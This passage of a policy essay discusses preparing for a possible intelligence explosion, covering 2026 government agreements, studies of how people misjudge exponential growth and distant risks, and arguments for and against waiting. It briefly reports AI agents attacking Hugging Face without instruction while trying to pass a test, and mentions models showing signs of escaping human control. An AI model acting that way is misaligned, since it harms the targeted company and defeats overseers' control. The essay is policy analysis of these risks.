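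Governments also need ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. They could limit how fast capabilities rise, prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres, or require companies to run some automated research on computers with no outside connection. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share information about incidents, rehearse an explosion in war games and develop ways to verify agreements. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favoured.

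The third priority is to help society adapt. Governments would write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control. They would learn to use AI safely in their own work, limit what officials may do with it, and give citizens tools to detect abuses. They would also pay for better medical defences against engineered diseases. Chan and colleagues want much of this to start beforehand because legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

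Some policies on their list, such as medical defences, incident reports and secure test environments, would be worth having even if fears of superintelligence were unjustified. Others, such as a cap on how fast capabilities may rise or a switch that pauses automated research, make little sense unless AI might accelerate its own development. So the committee's 2016 claim that almost the same policies would serve in either case no longer holds, though it may have been roughly right at the time, since it covered only the near to medium term.

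Horvitz's part in both documents shows how far expert advice had moved. He helped to write in 2009 that scientists should share their comfort with the public, and in 2026 that society was not sufficiently prepared. The change is consistent with the reason he and Selman had given, slow progress, because by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it. But neither document explains why he or McIlraith changed their minds, and the views of two of the panel's 25 members cannot show what the rest now think. Dietterich, another member, still objected in 2023 to survey questions that took human-level AI for granted.

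The authors from AI companies have interests too. Rules that slowed everyone might protect the leading companies from newcomers, and Brakel worries that governments might shield companies from liability in return for inspections. But embedded auditors and caps on capability would restrict the authors' own employers, which makes the proposals harder to dismiss as advertising.

### Washington and Beijing

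During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government had announced talks about superintelligence in the sense of AI far beyond the best human minds. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed replacing it with "super intelligence", as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The Chinese government's version of the same sentence refers to an "AI Dialogue", as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

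Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). When they discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account repeated the principle of human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

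That month *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is not policy, but *Qiushi* is an authoritative outlet, so its publication there is good evidence that the subject had become respectable in Beijing. The essay also explicitly mentions an intelligence explosion, which the 22 leaders did not.

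### Which texts bind anyone

Attention to a possible intelligence explosion is easy to measure by counting statements, but planning for one requires giving somebody a new duty, budget or power.

| 2026 text | What it provides or requests | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Government support for tools to pace automated AI research | A request |
| Leaders' call, September | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new institution | A request, open to more signatures |
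| Chan and colleagues' paper, September | Visibility, constraints and preparation | Proposals |
| US–China agreement, September | Talks and a channel for incidents | An agreement to communicate |
| Paris Call, November | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | A pledge |
| Norway–Britain letter of intent, November | Possible joint work on testing and oversight | Expressly nonbinding |

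The two texts from November were attempts to make earlier calls more practical. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the leaders' call among the efforts it builds on. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power. Three days later, Norway and Britain agreed in a letter to explore working together on model testing. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that they intend to follow the letter with a more specific memorandum.

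The US–China channel is the most concrete of these measures because it could work before anyone agrees on limits. If an AI system attacked Chinese networks, for example, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But they might not use a channel for incidents to report that a company's research had begun to accelerate, since that could happen without an incident.

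Some rules on advanced AI are binding, including laws that California and New York passed in 2025. Chan and colleagues reviewed these laws and European rules, and concluded that current reporting requirements either poorly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what to measure. A company could therefore meet every reporting requirement while officials remained unable to tell whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

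The American government has also shown that it can act quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls led to the complete suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026. It described the policy as chaotic, with few rules and little transparency. Export controls determine who may have access to a model and were not designed to regulate whether its developer may use it to build the next one.

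## Experiments on how people and voters treat distant dangers

The scientists and officials who set aside the idea of an intelligence explosion gave reasons, but other things may also have influenced them. People often misjudge anything that grows quickly, and they can find remote events hard to picture. Politicians may also get little credit for preventing a disaster. Researchers have tested these ideas mostly with savings, floods and bridges, so some studies apply to AI better than others.

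### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue an exponentially growing series by intuition. Participants continued it at a steady rate that was much too low, typically using less than a fifth of the true exponent, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. If a quantity doubles at every step, someone who uses exactly a fifth of the true exponent expects it to grow by about 15 per cent a step. After ten steps, they expect it to have grown fourfold when it has actually grown about a thousandfold.

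As the title of that follow-up paper suggests, showing people more of the series did not help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made much smaller errors when the numbers fell instead of rising, though only about a quarter of those who worked with numbers extrapolated correctly. A chart of the computing power needed for a fixed AI ability, which falls over time, might therefore mislead people less than a chart of rising ability.

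Later studies also found that people underestimate exponential growth. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. Someone who makes that mistake would expect $1,000 at 7 per cent interest to grow to $3,800, when it would actually grow to about $15,000.

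Forecasts of AI show a similar pattern. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public, experts and superforecasters to predict the length of software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time. The length was then 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4, but the public's median date for reaching 8 hours was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. If the length kept doubling at the rate implied by the public's own short-term forecast, it would reach 8 hours around the end of 2027. Underestimating exponential growth would produce this pattern, because the error is small over one doubling and large over several. But some respondents may have expected progress to slow down.

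The bias explains public opinion better than expert scepticism, because people who build growth models calculate instead of guessing. Correcting for it can also lead to overestimates of growth, like the 1960 model in which world population became infinite.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists people's tendency to misjudge growth among the reasons that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise them. It reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. Such a test can show which messages work, but not that misjudging growth is why others fail.

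### Remote events and human extinction

According to construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about an event more abstractly the further away it seems in time, place, social connection or likelihood. Someone moving house next year may think of a fresh start, but the day before the move they think of boxes and a van. For most people, an intelligence explosion is remote in several of these ways. People can still care about things they think of abstractly, though, such as justice.

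Experiments on public policy suggest that doubt about future benefits reduces support more than the delay does. In *Why do citizens discount the future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found that people gave significantly less support to a policy when its benefits came later, largely because they were unsure the benefits would arrive. In *Does Timing Matter?*, an earlier version of the work that used a hypothetical Social Security reform, people mainly doubted that the government would use the money wisely. Impatience explained less. Someone could therefore believe that an intelligence explosion is close and still oppose paying for preparations because they expect officials to waste the money.

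Extinction raises a separate question about how people judge the size of a loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater than that between the first and second, because only extinction destroys the whole human future, but he predicted that most people would disagree. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction on 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities.

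As Parfit expected, most people wanted extinction prevented but did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left survivors who could recover. Schubert and colleagues attribute this largely to a focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. Participants did find extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

This may explain why appeals to future generations persuade fewer people than those making them expect. It explains much less about why many people think an intelligence explosion is too distant to plan for. Someone who counts only people alive today still has strong reason to prevent extinction, since a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Schubert and colleagues also told participants to assume that the catastrophe happened, whereas people who consider the danger too distant mostly doubt that it will.

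### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in about 3,100 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It followed each county over time and allowed for national swings. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

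Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles would cost $6.7 million and reduce damage in the next cycle by $49.4 million, or about $7 for every dollar spent. Counting later years as well, they put the saving at about $15 per dollar. The single-cycle estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

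The government nevertheless spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Spending just before an election won no more votes than earlier spending, so voters did not seem impatient in the usual sense. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, as with payments to farmers for lost crops. Money for shared needs, such as clearing debris, had no clear effect. Nearly all preparation for an intelligence explosion, such as auditors, secure data centres and emergency plans, would serve shared needs.

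Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters care only about relief. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent would put prevention first and 20 per cent would put relief first. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. More spending on prevention raised the share who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for more spending on relief. A second survey in 2023 gave similar results, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain the findings.

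Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters approved nine of 11 state referendums devoted to disaster preparedness (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects. The preparedness sample is so small that one more rejection would have removed the gap.

The two studies can be reconciled, because respondents in the survey knew what each governor had spent, whereas real voters rarely hear about a flood that a levee prevented. Voters can therefore value prevention and still fail to reward it, which leaves a president with the weak incentive that Healy and Malhotra measured. Publicizing prevention might help more than trying to make people less short-sighted.

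A disaster can provide the publicity, but not reliably. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 30 per cent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent called flood protection their top concern, though the question had changed, which exaggerates the drop. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports that Americans who had lived through more disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness than others. The attention that followed the attack on Hugging Face may also fade.

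The estimate of $15 saved per dollar does not apply to AI. Floods and storms recur, so researchers can compare damage in places that prepared with damage in places that did not, but they cannot do this for an intelligence explosion, which has never happened.

### How politicians and officials decide

Politicians might neglect the future because they tend to judge things as voters do, or because they fear how voters will react. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, asked more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada to choose between two ways of dealing with a busy bridge in poor repair. They could patch it within months and gain 10 years of use, or disrupt traffic for five years while building a new bridge that would last at least 60 years.

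Most of the politicians chose the new bridge in all three years of the survey. Support was about 12 percentage points lower in 2021 and 2022, when the question described the traffic delays more vividly. Some of that drop may have other causes, because the revised question also made the repairs quicker, and Sheffer and colleagues did not assign the two versions at random. Politicians who thought voters focused on the short term were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters looked further ahead. The time left until the next election made no detectable difference.

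The politicians were therefore not entirely short-sighted, but their view of voters mattered and may be wrong. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* found, in a survey experiment with American state legislators and members of the public, that the public was as interested in disaster preparedness as in relief. The legislators said they were less responsive to voters' wishes on preparedness.

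The bridge was a favourable case for long-term thinking, because everyone knows that old bridges fail and new ones work, but preparing for an intelligence explosion means making sacrifices for an uncertain benefit. Politicians may be no better at this than other people. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* reports experiments with serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, who were at least as prone to common decision-making errors as ordinary citizens.

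Between April and July 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security specialists, 87 per cent of whom worked or had worked for the government. Sixty-three per cent expected systems resembling AGI by 2032 and 80 per cent by 2035, with superintelligence about five years later. The median respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

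These specialists did not think the matter remote, and all of them answered before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. However, they are not typical of officials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional contacts and recommendations, and 93 per cent of those who took part had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, supported the survey. Opinions varied widely, with the middle half of answers about loss of control running from 15 to 75 per cent. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Tkeshelashvili, at the launch, described respondents as "very confident" that AI would escape human control, a much stronger claim than the median answer of 33 per cent supports.

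Elected politicians have probably thought about AI less. In a YouGov poll of British members of parliament, described in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 per cent were optimistic about AI but only 23 per cent felt they understood what it meant for society. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* reports that over 100 British parliamentarians had backed a statement on the extinction risk from superintelligence by February 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had asked them to sign it, so the number shows that lawmakers will take a public position when briefed, but it doesn't measure what parliament as a whole believes.

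### Whether fear of extinction displaces other concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does already. In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different accounts of AI's risks and then reported their concerns. Warnings of catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern.

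The result is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed supply of worry, because the sample was large and Hoes and Gilardi found the same thing in both countries. The University of Zurich, where they work, called these the first systematic data on the question, so independent replication would be valuable.

Institutions may behave differently from individuals, because a person can worry about two things at once while a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but notes that it leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Testing those effects would require tracking budgets and staff over several years.

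### Reasons people might exaggerate the danger

Psychology can also explain why people worry. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more worried about catastrophe after reading a short account of it, although the danger had not changed. Films and novels have offered such accounts for decades. People can also find an imaginary machine more convincing when someone describes it as having a mind and desires, though researchers have not yet measured how much this adds to fear of AI.

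Vivid events can also lead to spending on the wrong precautions. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the United States may have spent too much on airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the threat was so memorable and the checks so visible. A dramatic AI incident might likewise lead to expensive rules that guard against a repeat of that incident but offer little protection against a different failure.

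Loyalty to a group could strengthen such fears. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes support spreading "through existing networks" as people learn from one another. Good information spreads this way, but so would a mistaken belief among colleagues who trust each other. Counting supporters cannot show which is spreading, because a hundred people who all relied on the same briefing provide little more evidence than one.

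Companies may also have a financial motive to warn that their products could overpower humanity, because such warnings make the products seem more capable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether these warnings caused the surge of investment in AI. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the faster development of AI then made more people worry about existential risk. Companies also have commercial reasons to play down danger, particularly when they face regulation or lawsuits.

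The experiments on exponential growth are stronger evidence of bias than any of these examples of exaggeration, because researchers knew the right answer and could measure the error. They can't measure how far people overrate or underrate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the true probability.

### Why a biased belief can still be true

Explaining why a person holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Someone who underestimates exponential growth might still be right that an intelligence explosion is a century away, if chips run short or ideas become too hard to find, and someone who fears one because of a film might also be right.

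Bias affects how much others should learn from an opinion. Suppose that officials would dismiss the danger 90 per cent of the time if it were unreal and 60 per cent if it were real. A listener who began with even odds should respond to a dismissal by raising the chance that the danger is unreal to 60 per cent. If officials would dismiss it 90 per cent of the time in either case, the listener should stay at 50 per cent, because the dismissal would be evidence neither for the danger nor against it.

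The same reasoning applies to warnings from people who would give them regardless of the facts, but not to an argument or measurement that others can check. An estimate of the returns to research effort is as good as its data and method, even if whoever made it fears AI or owns shares in an AI company.

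## Whether a distant danger justifies waiting

Planning for an intelligence explosion may need to start now even if the event is decades away. The right time to start also depends on how long the preparations take, what they cost and what else people could do with the money and attention.

### What someone must believe to ignore the risk

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that ignoring the risk completely requires a confident belief in at least one of four propositions:

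1. Human-level AI is very remote.
2. It would carry no major risk even if somebody built it.
3. People can do very little useful work on the problem yet.
4. It would not matter if AI destroyed humanity.

Almost everyone thinks human extinction would matter, so the argument depends on the other three claims. A person need not be sure of any one of them. Someone who gives each a 70 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should be 97 per cent sure that at least one is true. The remaining 3 per cent is the chance that human-level AI is fairly near, dangerous and open to influence, which is when preparation would help most.

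Those inputs are invented, but a comparison with asteroids suggests that 3 per cent would be far too high to ignore. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that many models put impacts that threaten civilisation at least 500,000 years apart, though some do not rule out one every 100,000 years. Even the higher rate gives a chance of just under 0.1 per cent in the next century, and people still think asteroid defence is worth studying. The comparison is limited because astronomers have physical evidence of how often asteroids hit, whereas the odds for AI are mostly opinion. Watching for asteroids also deprives nobody of anything useful, while some measures against AI would.

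### How much confidence each belief deserves

Well-informed forecasts for AI that could do its own research, or most other intellectual work, now run from next year to the second half of the century, so it is hard to be confident that human-level AI is very remote. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes testing such confidence at a conference, where most of a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists tentatively suggested a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and AI scoring highly on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

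Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had no real model of future progress, since anyone who knows what is impossible within ten years should easily be able to say what is impossible within two. This is a little unfair. AGI needs many abilities at once, so a person can doubt that all of them will arrive in ten years without knowing which will arrive in two. But listing what AI currently lacks doesn't predict when it will gain those abilities. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* dismissed the idea partly because AI systems were typically useless outside a single task, which is no longer true.

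Some of the writers Sotala and Yampolskiy review thought human-level AI would carry no major risk. Whitby observed that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority. But people think at roughly similar speeds and cannot copy themselves, and an AI that could copy itself might gain great power without being smarter than people. Jenkins thought a machine would act against people only if somebody programmed it to value itself above them. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, since the agents were mainly trying to pass a test.

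The claim that people can do little useful work was the most reasonable of the three a decade ago. Nobody in 2014 could have run the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, because they required capable language models. Early work still had some value. In 2016, researchers were proposing work on how to stop AI from exploiting loopholes in its reward, years before anyone could study the problem in powerful agents. The claim is no longer credible, because researchers now have such agents to test and auditors have companies to inspect.

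### The case for waiting

The four propositions leave out cost. Someone could reject all of them and still think that other problems deserve the effort more.

In *If and Then* (2007), which discusses nanotechnology and human enhancement, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people should not squander on incredible futures while existing technologies need attention. He describes a habit of imagining something merely possible, then treating it as a fact that demands a response. For example, if people could ever defeat ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder.

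The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the singularity was distracting people from a much nearer danger. In a reply to Chalmers that AirVectors quotes, he called thinking about it "a singularly imprudent pastime". In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, Dennett (2015) says he is more worried about "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He argues that each step towards relying on them makes sense, as when a doctor defers to a more accurate diagnostic system, but people gradually lose the skills they would need if the machines failed.

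A more recent version comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to arguments that multiply a small probability of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people. The product outweighs any present injustice, so the method always puts extinction first. They add that the probabilities are personal judgements presented as measurements, and that a focus on extinction suits AI companies because it doesn't require them to give up anything in the near term.

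Waiting may also make the work better, since researchers can fit their methods to the technology once they know what it looks like. The legal scholar Richard Posner, as summarised by Sotala and Yampolskiy, thought dedicated efforts could wait but that people should gather information in the meantime. This is the most sensible form of the too-distant view because it allows that the forecast may be wrong.

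### Replies to the distraction argument

Nordmann accepts some warnings that begin with "if". When people hear that the Netherlands will flood if present warming continues, they ask whether it is likely to continue and whether they can stop it, and he approves of those questions because they are about present conditions. In its audit of Anthropic, METR similarly asked whether AI research was speeding up, so by this standard the audit was not idle speculation. In 2007, Nordmann also criticized people who wanted to change criminal law in case machines gained more agency. Their concern has become more practical now that hundreds of AI agents have attacked a company without anyone telling them to.

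Dennett's worry about ceding authority to AI has turned out to be part of the problem he dismissed. A laboratory that lets AI supervise AI because its staff cannot keep up is ceding authority in much the way he feared, and its staff may lose the expertise to take it back.

The objection to infinite futures is a good one, but the case for preparation does not need them, because even a small chance of killing everyone alive today is an enormous expected loss. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers a related complaint that fear of AI resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes even a tiny probability decisive. He points out that the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent, which is not tiny. Loi and colleagues are right that this figure is only opinion, but a decision to wait also relies on a probability,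 which the people who make that decision seldom state.

Experiments have found that warnings of catastrophe do not reduce people's concern about present harms, but funding for one may still take money from the other. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, directed to AI safety research, but this figure does not show where the money would have gone otherwise. Bengio argues that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms should be allies, because both want public oversight of the same companies. That is true of general oversight, but a regulator would still have to choose between inspecting a hiring algorithm and inspecting a laboratory.

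### Discounting and lead time

Economists usually count a future loss for less than a present one, partly because money set aside now can earn interest. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a trillion-dollar loss 50 years away counts as about $228 billion today (1/1.03^50, or about 23 per cent, of a trillion). If preparing now made that loss one percentage point less likely, it would be worth spending up to about $2.3 billion. The discount rate would have to be nearly 10 per cent to shrink the loss to a hundredth of its value. At ordinary rates, then, a distant danger can still justify some spending now, though less than a near one would.

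Interest is also an argument for saving now and preparing later, since a dollar invested at 3 per cent grows to $4.38 in 50 years. The argument works for things money can buy quickly, but not for a treaty or a corps of experienced inspectors, which take time as well as money.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answers Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The asteroid is certain to arrive on a known date, so the example shows only that distance alone does not justify waiting. Bengio argues that not knowing when the danger will arrive makes an early start more urgent, since laws, regulators and treaties can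 take years or decades to put in place.

Suppose that preparation takes eight years and there is a 10 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within that time. If the explosion does come that soon, a government that waits for certainty will be unprepared. One that starts today won't have finished either, but it will have done half the work if the explosion comes in four years. If the yearly risk is constant, starting five years from now raises the chance of being too late to finish from 10 to 16 per cent. And if certainty comes only a year or two ahead, a government that waits for it will be unprepared whenever the explosion comes, even a century from now.

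Preparations for an intelligence explosion would probably go unused for a long time, and perhaps for ever. If they would reduce the damage by a fifth, and there is a 10 per cent chance of needing them, they are worth up to 2 per cent of the damage, even though the money will seem wasted nine times out of ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, compares waiting for certainty to shopping for home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. It argues that much preparation costs little if nobody ends up needing it. A company could, for example, promise to add certain safeguards if tests find a particular dangerous ability, and pay only for the tests until then.

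False alarms waste money, and people who prepared for a danger that never came may ignore the next warning. This is a reason to avoid announcing dates, but it doesn't justify failing to prepare.

### Whether a clear warning will come

Waiting would be safer if people could count on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion was near, but Yudkowsky argues that they can't. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people not wanting to look foolish by panicking. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it rings, everyone knows that leaving is acceptable.

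Yudkowsky thinks there will be many signs that AGI is coming but no clear alarm, because people can explain away each sign. When a computer won at chess, many decided that chess was easier than it had looked. Experts may not recognise the signs either. In 1901, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later he helped to achieve it. Yudkowsky accepts that these examples are selective, since other people have said "50 years" and been right. His point is that a technology can look equally far off whether it is two years away or 50.

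He has been right so far that there is no agreed sign. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of an achievement that could serve as an alarm, if people agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI reached that standard in 2025, but the following spring the median expert on the LEAP panel still expected AGI around 2050. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled can also be disputed, because its range is wide and its evidence is redacted.

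Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about what people would do without an alarm. He expected the heads of major research groups to keep ridiculing the danger until the end, but in 2026 several of them publicly called for restraint. Something closer to a "warning shot" moved many people. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* uses that term for events such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, and the attack on Hugging Face fits the description.

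MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a sign in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' labour. This would be hard to apply because the result depends on the measure used. On 2026 figures, that point is some way off if measured by AI's share of Anthropic's research work (26 per cent), very close if measured by the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks (46 per cent), and long past if measured by Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code (over 80 per cent). Someone would therefore also have to design a measure beforehand and get it agreed.

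People who postpone the work may keep postponing it even if the signs get stronger. In the early years of his institute, Yudkowsky noticed that supporters who planned to donate "next year" often still had the same plan a year later. He advises anyone who means to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing the best plan they can think of, and to publish it.

### What can be left to later AI

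Another argument for waiting can be made even if an explosion is near. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over regardless of any other preparation, and an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than we can, so people should work only on alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with this for some problems and propose a test for the rest. A problem needs attention now if it will arise before AI can help with it, or if the chance to solve it will have passed by then. Early work is also worthwhile if it makes AI's help available sooner or to more people.

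| Problem | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly later | AI would soon overtake the work |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly later | It would probably arrive late in the explosion |
| A small group seizing power | Now | Less advanced AI may be enough, and the group would control what came next |
| Sharing power between rival countries | Now | The winner would have no reason to share |
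| Rules for using resources in space | Now | Early agreements set precedents that can last for decades |
| Officials' use of AI advice | Now | Procurement and training are slow |

The argument about rival countries depends on neither country knowing which will win. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of having them all, so both could gain from a promise to share. Once one has won, it no longer has that reason to agree. But the winner could break an earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making it credible would be very hard.

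AI researchers have a similar opportunity that will not last. They can refuse to work for companies they consider reckless, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

The test requires people to guess the order in which abilities and dangers will arrive. It is most reliable where the delay comes from human institutions, since even a superintelligent adviser that could draft a treaty in seconds could not make legislatures ratify it that quickly. Leaving a problem to later AI also assumes that the AI will be trustworthy, which makes alignment work more important.

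### Cheap steps and costly ones

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on some precautions. A rule requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does would take staff time and might expose some secrets, but a government could repeal it if progress stalled. The reports would also provide the information Posner wanted people to gather while they waited. Someone who thinks an explosion is probably 50 years away therefore has good reason to support such a rule now.

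Halting research is much harder to justify under uncertainty. Bengio accepts that going slower could mean curing cancer later. Suppose a five-year halt delayed advances that would have saved a million lives a year, so that five million people died. Counting only people alive today, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points to save more lives than were lost. Someone who puts that chance at 5 per cent, and thinks a halt would remove a tenth of it, should expect the halt to save 40 million lives. But if they put the chance at one in 10,000, they should oppose the halt, since even removing the whole risk would save only 800,000.

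MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that starting an intelligence explosion sooner, rather than delaying it, could make it gentler, because faster progress in algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later. Acting on this idea would be risky for anyone unsure of the growth models, since nobody can take back an algorithm once others have learned it.

A government gives up less by building the ability to halt AI development than by halting it. Training inspectors, developing ways to verify an agreement and testing procedures for pausing work in a data centre would all take years, and a government could have these measures ready without ever using them.
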